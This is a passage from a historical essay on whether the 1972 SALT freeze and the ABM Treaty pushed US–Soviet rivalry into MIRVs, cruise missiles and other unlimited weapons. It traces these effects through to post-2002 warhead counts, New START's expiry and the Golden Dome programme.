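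The wish to hit more Soviet targets explains the programme better. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told Congress in the late 1960s that the idea of MIRVs originally came from a need to cover more targets. The number of targets was growing quickly because the Soviet Union added 200 to 300 missiles a year during the SALT talks. Krepon names the Soviet build-up and the American policy of aiming at Soviet forces as the two main reasons for MIRVs, and the ABM Treaty affected neither of them.

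Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, wrote in a 1985 essay that MIRVs also appealed because Congress was hostile to military spending and they were a cheap way to have more warheads survive a Soviet attack. The armed services had pushed for them too, with the Joint Chiefs pressing McNamara to speed up development in 1967 and opposing a moratorium on testing in 1969. Krepon doubts that either technology or vested interests at home explain the huge number of warheads, though he accepts that new technology explains when MIRVs arrived and that competing laboratories help explain why so many designs followed.

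Officials also defended MIRVs as a bargaining chip. According to Krepon's *Why MIRV?*, Foster said in 1969 that MIRVs "could become the subject of proper negotiations" if the Soviets turned out not to be defending their cities. The ABM Treaty largely met this condition three years later, when the Soviet Union gave up the right to defend its whole territory. Yet Kissinger's next proposal would have stopped Soviet tests and left the American MIRVs in place, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the United States had built them to trade away.

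### Limits as a way to gain an advantage

The historian John Maurer argues in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018) that American leaders used arms control to move competition into areas where the United States was stronger. The United States led in electronics and precision manufacturing, while the Soviet Union could build more and larger missiles. A limit on launchers prevented the Soviets from answering better American warheads with more missiles. Laird told Nixon that under the agreement the United States could keep improving Minuteman's accuracy "at a very small price".

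If Maurer is right, at least some of the people who made the policy wanted it to shift rivalry into other weapons. Smith and Laird predicted similar effects from a limit on launchers, but Smith thought the result would be dangerous and Laird thought it would help the United States.

Maurer makes a similar argument about the ABM Treaty in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. Laird and Packard believed that the United States would eventually build much better missile defences than the Soviet Union, and they wanted Safeguard at twelve sites. By autumn 1969 they had concluded that Congress would not pay for it. They then supported strict limits, to keep the Soviets from building more than Congress would allow the United States. In 1970, when senators seemed willing to fund more sites, the Pentagon began asking for four American sites to one Soviet site.

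Nixon settled for equal numbers, but the treaty still contained much of what Laird and Packard wanted. The United States could test interceptors at agreed ranges, research new kinds of defence, and withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Smith and the Secretary of State, William Rogers, supported limits because they thought missile defences made war more likely. They saw the treaty as a permanent restraint, while Laird and Packard saw it as a way to delay competition until the United States was ready to win it.

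Maurer's evidence shows clearly what Laird and Packard wanted, but less clearly how much they determined the result, since he describes the treaty as a compromise with officials who wanted stability. The plan to gain an advantage through MIRVs went badly at first. Maurer concedes that the larger Soviet missiles could carry more warheads, which generally offset American improvements in that period. He thinks the strategy eventually worked, because an agreement signed in 1991 made the Soviets dismantle half of their heaviest missiles. Kieninger considers it self-defeating because of what happened in the 1970s. Both historians agree that Nixon's officials wanted competition to continue where they thought the United States was ahead.

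### Spending, megatons and targets

If the 1972 agreements moved American effort into warheads, the budget should show it. Wohlstetter shows that inflation-adjusted American spending on strategic forces fell from over $19 billion in the peak years of the late 1950s and early 1960s to $6.77 billion in 1974. Spending on offensive weapons alone fell by almost two-thirds between 1962 and 1974. Kieninger claims that the Interim Agreement forced Nixon to put more resources into strategic weapons. Wohlstetter's figures show no such rise, but they end only two years after the agreement, so they cannot rule out a later one.

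Wohlstetter also objects to counting warheads, because the largest American one was about a thousand times as powerful as the smallest. The total explosive power of American strategic weapons peaked at two and a half times its 1972 level. He prefers equivalent megatonnage, which reflects the area a weapon can damage. It raises each weapon's yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds, because a large explosion wastes much of its energy close to the target. By this measure, the American force of 1972 was about half as destructive as at its peak around 1960.

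These figures are good evidence against the claim that the American arsenal grew more destructive every year, but they are less useful for judging MIRVs. In a hypothetical case, a missile carries three 0.2-megaton warheads instead of one 1-megaton warhead. Its total yield falls by 40 per cent. Its equivalent megatonnage is 3 × 0.2^(2/3), or 1.03, so the area it can damage barely changes, but it can attack three silos instead of one. The number of warheads matters most for a first strike. In Wohlstetter's own figures, American offensive warheads increased by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, before most of the MIRVs were in service.

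Falling budgets are also weak evidence that competition had slowed, because with MIRVs a country could attack several times as many targets while spending less.

### Did the freeze move effort into warheads?

The American multiple-warhead programme was mainly a continuation of earlier work. The president had approved it seven years before the Interim Agreement, and its tests had ended two years before the signing. The freeze also freed few American resources for warheads, because there was no large missile programme to cut. The United States had stopped adding land-based missiles by 1968, and the agreement let it keep all it had. Minuteman III and Poseidon were also designed before the freeze, so it did not shape them as the Washington Treaty had shaped heavy cruisers.

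The freeze could still have protected the MIRV programme politically, because it came with the assurances of further weapons work that Gray cited. Congress might have cut the programme without those assurances, although senators might also have been more willing to pay for more weapons if there had been no agreement.

The case that the freeze displaced rivalry is stronger for the Soviet Union, because it was still building launchers when the freeze began. With no more silos allowed, it had a reason to put more warheads on each missile, and it deployed three new types of land-based missile with MIRVs, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. But the CIA had found signs of a Soviet MIRV programme three years before the agreement, and Soviet leaders had American MIRVs to match with or without a freeze. Wohlstetter found that Soviet strategic spending rose steadily, roughly in line with the economy, up to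 the mid-1970s. That shows no sudden shift, though total spending would not reveal money moving from silos to warheads.

Without the freeze, the Soviet Union might have built both more missiles and MIRVs. At 200 to 300 missiles a year, it would have added 1,000 to 1,500 launchers over the five years of the agreement, though it might have slowed down anyway because it had caught up with the United States. With four warheads on each, 1,000 extra missiles would have carried 4,000 more warheads. The freeze could have led the Soviet Union to deploy MIRVs sooner and still left it with fewer warheads than it would otherwise have built.

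## Cruise missiles and other weapons outside the 1972 freeze

The long-range cruise missile is a more likely case than American MIRVs of rivalry moving into other weapons. Within weeks of the Interim Agreement's signing in May 1972, Laird asked Congress for another $1.3 billion for strategic weapons, according to Air University's *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*. Most of the money was for the B-1 bomber and for Trident, a new submarine and its missiles, but $20 million was for a nuclear cruise missile for submarines to fire at targets on land. The agreement did not cover bombers or cruise missiles, and it let each country replace old submarines with new ones.

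A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet aircraft that carries a warhead. The Tomahawk, which grew out of Laird's request, was about 20 feet long and narrow enough to fit in a torpedo tube. It flew at only 530 miles an hour, but it could stay below 200 feet, where radar has difficulty finding anything. *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) compares the missile's radar reflection to a seagull's. Small navigation errors build up over a flight of several hours, so the missile periodically measured the height of the ground beneath it, compared the readings with a stored map and corrected its course. Its designers expected it to land within 100 to 300 feet of its target.

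### Did the freeze produce the cruise missile?

Laird told Congress that the United States needed the extra money as a hedge in case relations with the Soviet Union broke down, and as a bargaining chip for the next talks. The bargaining argument had some basis, because the Soviet Union had refused to discuss its own naval cruise missiles in SALT and American officials thought it might change its mind if it faced similar weapons. Laird also wanted to show that the United States would match the Soviet build-up. Foster, his research director, worried that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles might become able to shoot down ballistic warheads. Huisken thinks neither man had a convincing case for the new weapon.

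The freeze itself gave the United States another reason to develop cruise missiles. Because the agreement limited missile submarines, the United States would have to retire its old Polaris boats as newer ones entered service. If it refitted them with cruise missiles, it could keep them and add to its strategic weapons. But Pentagon analysts had begun discussing cruise missiles for ten old Polaris boats around 1970, before the agreement. In November 1972, less than six months after the agreement, the Navy dropped the plan that depended most on the freeze and decided to design the missile for torpedo tubes instead.

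Much of the technology existed before the missile's debut, which Huisken calls "abrupt and unheralded". The Air Force had been studying a small cruise missile called SCAD since the late 1960s, mainly as a decoy to help bombers get past Soviet defences. The Navy began work on the Harpoon, a short-range anti-ship missile, after Egyptian missiles sank an Israeli destroyer in October 1967. By 1971 the Navy was also considering an anti-ship missile with a range of 300 to 500 miles.

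Laird had ordered work to start on a strategic cruise missile in January 1972, four months before the signing, so the agreement itself can't have given him the idea. He may have been anticipating it, though, since the two governments had announced in May 1971 that they would negotiate some limits on offensive weapons. He planned to use supplementary funds, but Congress never appropriated them, according to Engel in *The Politics of Naval Innovation*. The agreement probably made it easier to get the money.

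The armed services did not welcome the cruise missile. Air Force officers feared that a missile fired from outside Soviet airspace would make the B-1 unnecessary, and the Navy's carrier admirals feared it would compete with their aircraft. In June 1972 a staff officer telephoned Walter Locke, who ran the Navy's project, and told him to spend the new money on work the Navy could use afterwards. Locke understood that the programme was supposed to last a year.

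The arms talks helped keep the Air Force's cruise missile in development. In the summer of 1973 the Pentagon cancelled the missile, then called SCAD, after its estimated development cost had more than doubled in six months, to $700 million. An Air Force study had also found that SCAD would improve the B-1 bomber's chance of getting through air defences by only 1 per cent. Kissinger wrote to the Pentagon twice that summer that a strategic cruise missile would be useful in the negotiations, and in July the Pentagon revived the Air Force's missile as a bomber-launched weapon.

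This is good evidence that arms control led the United States to build a weapon it might otherwise have dropped. But Kissinger wanted the missile for a future agreement, and his request had little to do with the 1972 limits. The budget doesn't suggest a large shift of effort either, since the $20 million for the cruise missile was about 1.5 per cent of Laird's budget request.

The missile also proved hard to limit by agreement. At Vladivostok in 1974 the two governments agreed to count missiles launched from bombers if their range exceeded 600 kilometres. The Soviets then said this included cruise missiles, but the Americans said it meant only ballistic ones. Huisken thinks the Soviets were right, because the United States was not developing any long-range ballistic missile for bombers. He believes the dispute helped delay the next treaty, which gave American support for cruise missiles time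 to grow. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate* (1980) records that in June 1977 President Jimmy Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber and proposed putting cruise missiles on existing bombers instead.

Some American officials hoped the cruise missile would draw Soviet money into air defence, which the ABM Treaty did not limit. They estimated that the Soviet Union would need about $30 billion of new anti-aircraft missiles, $5–10 billion of radar aircraft and at least $25 billion of fighters. Huisken thinks these estimates are too high, because the Soviets were already building much of this to defend against American bombers. Even the SA-10, the anti-aircraft missile that most threatened cruise missiles, was a response to the B-1 bomber.

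### New weapons in return for support

The larger items in Laird's request mostly continued existing programmes. The B-1 programme dated from about 1966. Trident was also under way before the signing, and American briefing notes from May 1972, now in the National Security Archive, list it among the things the agreement would not affect. The politics of paying for these weapons did change in 1972.

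On 6 June Laird told reporters that he could not support the agreements if Congress refused money for the new submarine and other offensive weapons. The Joint Chiefs set similar conditions. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, explains that a president has to take such demands seriously because thirty-four senators can block a treaty, and military support is probably crucial to winning enough votes. The military can therefore insist that negotiators leave its favourite programmes alone, or ask for new ones afterwards. Miller also cites President Kennedy, who gave up on a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963 because he could not win over the Chiefs.

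Opponents of the agreements wanted the same weapons. Van Cleave (1972), who had advised the American SALT delegation, told senators in *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems* that the agreements gave up too much. He expected the Senate to approve them anyway, so he urged senators to vote "Yes, but…" and fund new weapons as well. He thought that if this seemed inconsistent with arms control, the agreements were to blame.

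Nixon wanted the weapons but disliked Laird's threat. He called it "too belligerent, too threatening" in a June 1972 recording, transcribed in the State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant*. Rogers worried that Senator Henry Jackson, a critic of the talks, might use the threat to delay ratification until Congress had settled the defence budget. The three men agreed that Rogers should tell the Senate that the agreements and the weapons were justified separately.

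In the same conversation Nixon admitted that there wasn't "a prayer" of getting a crash weapons programme through Congress. Van Cleave reports that the president had also suggested that the United States would spend an extra $15 billion a year without the agreements. If Nixon's private judgement was right, that sum was never realistic, and the bargain over ratification may have led to more spending on weapons the agreements didn't limit than there would have been with no agreement. However, Congress might have paid for Trident anyway.

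Some programmes also continued after losing their original purpose. The Navy had justified a manoeuvring warhead for Trident as a way to get past Soviet missile defences. Senator Thomas McIntyre asked Laird why the United States still needed it after the ABM Treaty restricted those defences. Laird replied that the Soviet Union was working on one too. He also asked for $60 million more to speed up research on defending missile silos, which he said was important because of the treaty. John Maury, the CIA's legislative counsel, attached a transcript of the exchange to his *Note to DCI from Legislative Counsel*.

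The bargain led to spending on weapons the freeze did not limit because Laird and the Chiefs used their influence over a Senate vote to protect programmes they already wanted, much as the Japanese navy had in 1930. The phrase "channelled competition" suggests a different cause. A government with enough political support for a treaty could refuse such a bargain, even if its rival kept building.

### The SS-19 and the SS-20

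The Soviet Union also found loopholes in the freeze itself. The Interim Agreement barred either country from replacing light missiles with heavy ones, a rule the Americans wanted because large missiles could carry more warheads. But the Soviets refused to define a heavy missile. The agreement also barred either side from "significantly" enlarging its silos. The negotiators took this to mean by more than 10 to 15 per cent, but did not specify whether the limit applied to depth, diameter or volume.

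If a cylindrical missile becomes 15 per cent wider and stays the same length, its volume grows by 32 per cent, the largest increase in missile size that the Americans said they would accept. If it also becomes 15 per cent longer, its volume grows by 52 per cent. The SS-19 had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, 45 per cent more than the 69 cubic metres of the SS-11 it replaced. The United States had declared that it would count any missile significantly larger than the existing light ones as heavy, but the Soviets had not agreed, and the Americans chose not to call the SS-19 a violation.

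The freeze probably didn't cause the Soviets to develop the SS-19. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* records American officials discussing three new Soviet long-range missiles within a year of the signing, one first tested before May 1972 and two soon after. Missiles ready to fly so soon must have been in development for years. When they learned of the SS-19's size, many Americans concluded that the Soviets had refused a definition in order to protect it. If they were right, the Soviets shaped the limit to fit a missile they already planned.

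The SS-20 was outside the agreement because its range, a little over 3,000 miles, was too short to count as an intercontinental missile. It carried three warheads and could reach all of Western Europe from a mobile launcher. The Soviet Union began deploying it in 1977 and had about 140 launchers by the end of 1979. This is close to what Bull had feared from a limit on intercontinental weapons alone.

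But the Soviet Union had been aiming medium-range missiles at Europe since 1959. It had deployed about 600 of the older SS-4s and SS-5s, with one warhead each, and 200 SS-20s would have carried as many warheads. The old missiles were due for replacement, so the SS-20 seems mainly to have continued that deployment. The best argument that the freeze shifted the rivalry into medium-range missiles is that Soviet engineers made the SS-20 from a smaller version of the SS-16, an intercontinental missile. The freeze may have made it more attractive to use that technology at shorter range, though Huisken offers no evidence that Soviet planners reasoned this way.

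The SS-20 led to more competition outside the freeze. Many NATO officials saw a ground-launched cruise missile as a cheap answer to it, and the United States began developing one in 1977.

### Closing the gaps

SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, dealt with several of these weapons. It finally defined a heavy missile, but as one larger than the SS-19, the largest light missile already deployed. It also limited each country to a combined total of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles, of which no more than 1,200 could be missiles. A separate protocol barred both countries from deploying land- or sea-based cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres, but only for two years.

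The rule on bombers left each country 120 places that it could fill only with bombers carrying cruise missiles. Huisken thinks this virtually guaranteed that the Soviet Union would modernize its bombers and eventually arm them with cruise missiles. He dates the Soviet decision to develop new cruise missiles to 1975 or 1976, and the negotiators didn't propose the rule until September 1977. The rule therefore can't have started the Soviet programme, but it may have encouraged the Soviets to build more of the missiles.

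The Senate never ratified SALT II. Support was already weak when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and ended its chances.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By then, the SS-20 had been in service for ten years and the American ground-launched cruise missile for four. The treaty is the best support for the bargaining-chip argument, because both countries gave up weapons they had already deployed.

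| Weapon | Why the 1972 freeze did not apply | Later restriction | Years after the 1972 signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-19 | No agreed definition of a heavy missile | SALT II, 1979, never ratified | 7 |
| Cruise missiles on bombers | Covered neither bombers nor cruise missiles | SALT II, 1979, never ratified | 7 |
| SS-20 | Range too short | 1987 treaty | 15 |
| Cruise missiles on land | Did not cover cruise missiles | Two-year limit in SALT II, then 1987 treaty | 7, then 15 |
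| Cruise missiles at sea | Did not cover cruise missiles | Two-year limit in SALT II, then American order of 1991 | 7, then 19 |

Cruise missiles were harder to limit than MIRVs because no one could reliably tell from a missile's appearance or test flights how far it could fly or whether its warhead was nuclear. The 1987 treaty avoided part of this problem by banning every ground-launched missile within its range limits, whatever the warhead. It did not cover missiles at sea, where Laird's programme had begun. President George H. W. Bush unilaterally withdrew the nuclear ones from American ships and submarines in 1991. In 2018 the Trump administration proposed putting nuclear cruise missiles back on submarines, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2022), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons.

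## What happened to offensive arms after the ABM Treaty ended

The superpowers deployed most of their MIRVs and cruise missiles while the ABM Treaty was in force. If limits on missile defence restrain offensive weapons, as the treaty's preamble claimed, the United States and Russia should have built more offensive weapons after the treaty ended in 2002. If the limits instead shifted the rivalry into offensive weapons, the offensive buildup should have slowed once they were gone.

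Supporters of missile defence have long argued that the ABM Treaty made the offensive arms race worse. In *Myths About Missile Defense and the Arms Race*, Spring (2000) claims that Soviet leaders saw an undefended United States as an invitation to seek a first-strike force. Soviet strategic warheads rose from roughly 2,000 in 1972 to 12,000 in 1990.

Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, cite the same increase as proof that the treaty failed. But their main argument, that Soviet forces responded little to American restraint, weakens Spring's. They quote Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." If Brown was right, the treaty probably did little to either encourage or prevent the Soviet build-up. Much of the increase came from MIRVs, which the Soviet Union had other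 reasons to build.

### Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme meant to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The ABM Treaty barred developing and testing defences in space, so the administration and its critics argued over how much of the programme was legal. Trachtenberg and colleagues say these disputes and opposition in Congress forced the administration to cut its plans heavily. The United States deployed no defences from the programme during the Cold War.

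SDI also complicated the talks on offensive cuts. Cameron explains in *Negotiating Primacy* that Soviet leaders feared SDI could stop the Soviet missiles that survived an American first strike, so they wanted limits on defences as well as on missiles. This dispute prevented an agreement on very deep cuts at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. The American position eventually prevailed in START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which cut offensive forces without new limits on defences.

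The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I while SDI continued, despite then-Senator John Kerry's claim that "you cannot have SDI and arms control at the same time". But SDI had shrunk by then, and the ABM Treaty still prohibited a nationwide defence. START I is therefore weak evidence that the Soviet Union would have accepted the same cuts if the United States had been building a large missile defence.

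Trachtenberg and colleagues also claim that Soviet programmes accelerated after the United States scaled back SDI. The warhead counts give little support for this. The Pentagon's estimates rose by about 1,000 warheads a year from 1979 to 1981. Another set of estimates rose from 7,000 in 1981 to 12,000 in 1990, or about 550 a year, though the two sets may not be comparable.

### Warhead numbers before and after 2002

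President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. He said the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and against hostile states that had a few missiles, such as North Korea. Senator Carl Levin had warned that abandoning the treaty and deploying defences could lead to "more nuclear weapons on Russian soil". Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

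Levin's warning was wrong about the number of warheads. In 2002 Bush and Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), which limited each country to 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. START I had allowed about 6,000. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Reassert Russian Might, Sort Of* put Russia's operational strategic warheads at about 3,500 around 2006, the fewest since the mid-1970s. Kristensen, Korda and Johns (2023), in *Nuclear Notebook*, counted 1,674 such warheads. The table also includes Spring's figures, a count for 2025 from the Federation of American Scientists (2025), and estimates for 2026 from Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

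| Year | Country | Deployed warheads | ABM Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Soviet Union | About 2,000 | Signed that year |
| 1990 | Soviet Union | About 12,000 | In force |
| 2000 | United States | 7,763 | In force |
| About 2006 | Russia | About 3,500 | Ended |
| 2023 | Russia | 1,674 | Ended |
| 2025 | Russia | 1,718 | Ended |
| 2026 | Russia | About 1,770 | Ended |
| 2026 | United States | About 1,770 | Ended |

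The counts for 2025 and 2026 cover all deployed warheads, whatever their range. They exceed New START's limit mainly because each bomber counted as one warhead under that treaty, while these estimates include the weapons kept at bomber bases.

The decline in warheads began under the ABM Treaty. START I's limit was about 6,000 warheads below the Soviet total of 1990, and SORT's upper limit was about 3,800 below START I's. These figures don't suggest that the decline sped up in 2002, when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Trachtenberg and colleagues nevertheless see the cuts after the withdrawal, which they call the largest in history, as proof that missile defence doesn't cause an arms race.

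The Cold War had ended, and Russia could not afford its Soviet arsenal. Spring predicted in 2000 that Russia would cut its forces whether or not the United States built a missile defence, because Russia's economy was less than a tenth the size of America's. Trachtenberg and colleagues also attribute the earlier Russian cuts to ageing missiles, economic decline and the loss of factories that were now in other countries. Spring's prediction was good, but if Russia was going to cut anyway, the cuts are weak evidence about the effect of ending the treaty.

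The United States also built very little defence after it withdrew. It began deploying interceptors in 2004, and by 2021 it had 44 in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 the ABM Treaty had allowed after 1974. They would still have broken the treaty's rules because of where they were and what they protected. Trachtenberg and colleagues note that Russia has more interceptors around Moscow alone.

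If all 44 American interceptors had worked perfectly, they could have stopped less than 3 per cent of Russia's 1,674 warheads. They would have mattered more after an American first strike. If only 5 per cent of the Russian warheads, about 84, had survived and half the interceptors had hit, the defence would have stopped about a quarter of the retaliation. That might worry a cautious planner, but the other 62 warheads would still have arrived. The end of the treaty therefore shows how Russia responded to a small defence, and it might have responded differently to a large one.

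### Russia keeps its multiple warheads

The arms controllers were better at predicting what kind of missiles Russia would have. START II, which the two countries signed in 1993, would have eliminated land-based missiles with MIRVs. It never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002 in response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

In 2000, members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, predicted that Russia might respond to a missile defence by keeping its old multiple-warhead missiles or fitting newer ones with MIRVs. Spring replied that MIRVs would be useless against defences that destroyed missiles soon after launch, before they could release their warheads. He conceded that MIRVs would help against ground-based interceptors that attacked warheads in mid-flight, the kind the United States later built.

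Russia did both things the scientists had predicted. In 2026 it still had about 40 Soviet-designed SS-18 missiles with ten warheads each, and it had about 204 newer Yars missiles with roughly three each. Together they carried about 1,010 of the roughly 1,090 warheads on its land-based missiles.

Rejecting START II freed Russia from the prospect of giving up most of its land-based warheads or building many more missiles to carry them. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote a description of the rejection as "largely symbolic", since the treaty was not in force, but this understates what Russia gained. But saving money was a good reason to keep MIRVs even if the United States had no missile defence. START II had also gone nine years without taking effect, so it might have failed anyway. The United States later removed the extra warheads from its own land-based missiles, and Russia did not follow.

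### The weapons Putin announced in 2018

On 1 March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons and said Russia had developed them in response to America's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and its deployment of missile defences. New START limited intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026), so some of the new weapons fell outside it.

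| Weapon | What it is | Under New START? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | Heavy intercontinental missile with about ten warheads | Yes |
| Avangard | Manoeuvring glider launched by an intercontinental missile | Yes, through its missile |
| Burevestnik | Nuclear-powered cruise missile | No |
| Poseidon | Nuclear-powered torpedo | No |
| Kinzhal | Shorter-range ballistic missile, launched from a fighter aircraft | No |

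The designs fit Putin's explanation fairly well. The Avangard can change course in flight, which makes it harder to intercept, and no missile interceptor can stop a torpedo. Russia could have designed some of these weapons to escape New START, but not all of them, because the treaty covered the Sarmat and the Avangard.

Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces whom Trachtenberg and colleagues quote, thinks American defences are very unlikely to pose a realistic threat to Russia's arsenal, but that they still led Russia to begin or resume several programmes after 2002. Trachtenberg and colleagues reject that explanation for the programmes. They cite Putin's calm reaction in 2001, and former American officials who told them that Russia was working on new offensive weapons well before the withdrawal.

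Putin's reaction is weaker evidence than they suggest, because he said in 2001 that Russia could overcome American defences, and he may have planned to build new weapons to make sure it could. The officials' point is stronger, but it doesn't rule out Podvig's account, since a government can revive an old project for a new reason. Missile defence probably influenced which weapons Russia chose to develop or finish.

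The effect on the size of Russia's arsenal was small. By early 2026 Russia had deployed only 12 Avangards, with one warhead each, and was still preparing to deploy the Sarmat. Most of its new weapons replaced older ones. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes Russia as near the end of a decades-long effort to replace most of its nuclear forces.

### China's larger arsenal

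China had more reason than Russia to fear a small American missile defence. In 2000 it had about 20 CSS-4 intercontinental missiles. The United States later had 44 interceptors, enough to fire two at each Chinese missile. If each missile carried one warhead, all of them survived an American attack, and each interceptor had a 50% chance of hitting, only about five Chinese warheads would have got through.

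In June 2000, 45 specialists on relations with China warned President Bill Clinton that the planned American missile defence would probably speed up Chinese modernization. Spring answered that China had begun modernizing in the 1980s, when the United States was obeying the ABM Treaty. The earlier start is good evidence that China was continuing an existing programme, though American plans could still have sped it up.

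China has since built far more than its old programme required. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* puts its arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. American missile defence may have contributed to the growth, but China could have overwhelmed 44 interceptors with far fewer warheads. China has also become much richer since 2000, and its rivalry with the United States has intensified, so its leaders had other reasons to want a larger force.

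### After New START

New START expired in February 2026, leaving no treaty limits on American or Russian strategic forces. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). But the Kremlin said in October that Washington had not replied, according to Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026).

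The Trump administration wants the next agreement to include China. China wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts first, and Russia wants any talks to take account of British and French weapons. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they did not agree on any limits. The Arms Control Association reported in December that no negotiations were under way and called for all five major nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces.

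The United States could expand its force most quickly by putting stored warheads on existing missiles and bombers. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the country has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, more than half of them in storage. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) expected the number of Russian launchers to stay about the same but the number of warheads on them to possibly rise. If either country deploys more warheads now, the end of New START will explain it more directly than the end of the ABM Treaty 24 years earlier.

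### Golden Dome

The United States is also planning a much larger missile defence. In January 2025 Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. Since 2002, American governments had said their defences were meant to stop only small attacks. The new programme, called Golden Dome, is closer to the nationwide defence that the ABM Treaty was written to prevent.

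Its first stage, due by 2028, is more modest. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that it will rely largely on existing equipment and is meant to deter a limited attack or a strike on American leaders. A second stage, planned for 2035, would add technology that is not ready. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, expects it to cost about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system fully meeting Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

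War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* argues that no defence against a major Russian or Chinese attack is in prospect. Such a system would have to stop hundreds or thousands of missiles or warheads, along with decoys and weapons designed to evade it. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports that Guetlein has warned that Golden Dome would probably end without additional funding. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă* reports that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have questioned the programme's cost and necessity.

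A large American shield like Golden Dome would be a better test of how defences affect offensive weapons than the 44 interceptors were. But Russia can now add warheads without breaking any treaty limit, and China was expanding its arsenal before Trump ordered the shield. If both countries build more warheads in the next decade, it will be difficult to tell how many are a response to Golden Dome.

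## What the historical cases share and where they differ

The table compares the weapons that countries built up under the naval and nuclear limits. The last column is a judgement about whether each weapon could do more damage, or gave a country more reason to strike first, than the weapon the treaty limited.

| Weapon and the limit it followed | Under way before the limit? | Did money move to it? | Did the limit shape its design? | Later limited? | More dangerous than the limited weapon? |
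|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers, battleship limits of 1922 | Partly | Some in Japan, little sign elsewhere | Yes | 1930 | Less |
| Aircraft carriers, battleship limits of 1922 | Yes | Little sign | Yes, mainly their size | Capped from the start | More, by 1941 |
| Large light cruisers and torpedo boats, quotas of 1930 | No | Some | Yes | 1936 | Less |
| Offensive missiles, ABM Treaty of 1972 | Yes | No sign | No | Launchers 1972, warheads 1991 | More |
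| American MIRVs, launcher freeze of 1972 | Yes | No sign | No | 1979 (unratified), 1991 | More |
| Soviet MIRVs, launcher freeze of 1972 | Yes | Possibly | Unclear | 1979 (unratified), 1991 | More |
| Long-range cruise missiles, launcher freeze of 1972 | Partly | A little | No | Land-based ones in 1987 | Too slow for a surprise attack, but harder to count |
| SS-20, launcher freeze of 1972 | Yes, as older models | No evidence | No | 1987 | Less for the United States, similar for Europe |

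Most of the nuclear weapons programs began before the limits, so much of their growth was a continuation of existing work. The naval limits shaped designs more because they specified tonnage and gun size, while the 1972 freeze mainly limited the number of launchers. Governments later limited nearly everything in the table, but they took six years to close the gaps in the London quotas and 19 to limit strategic warheads.

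The table includes only weapons that governments went on to build up, so it can't show how often limits push rivalry into other weapons. Historians have less reason to write about a weapon that a treaty did not limit and governments then neglected. In 1926 even the American heavy cruiser looked like such a weapon.

### Why spending and danger can move in opposite directions

Suppose a treaty frees a sum F that its members would have spent on the limited weapon. They move a share s of it to another weapon, and rivals respond with r of new money for each unit moved. Spending on the other weapon rises by F × s(1 + r), so total spending falls only if s(1 + r) is below 1. F is set at 100 for illustration.

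| Share moved (s) | Rivals' response (r) | Money moved | Money rivals add | s(1 + r) | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 0.9 | Down 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 1.2 | Up 20 |

If each unit of money spent on the new weapon creates 1.5 times as much danger as the same money spent on the old one, the first row gives 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35. Governments save money, but the new spending creates 35 per cent more danger than the spending the treaty stopped would have. If the new weapon is half as dangerous for the same money, the second row gives 1.2 × 0.5, or 0.6. Governments spend more, but the danger is 40 per cent lower.

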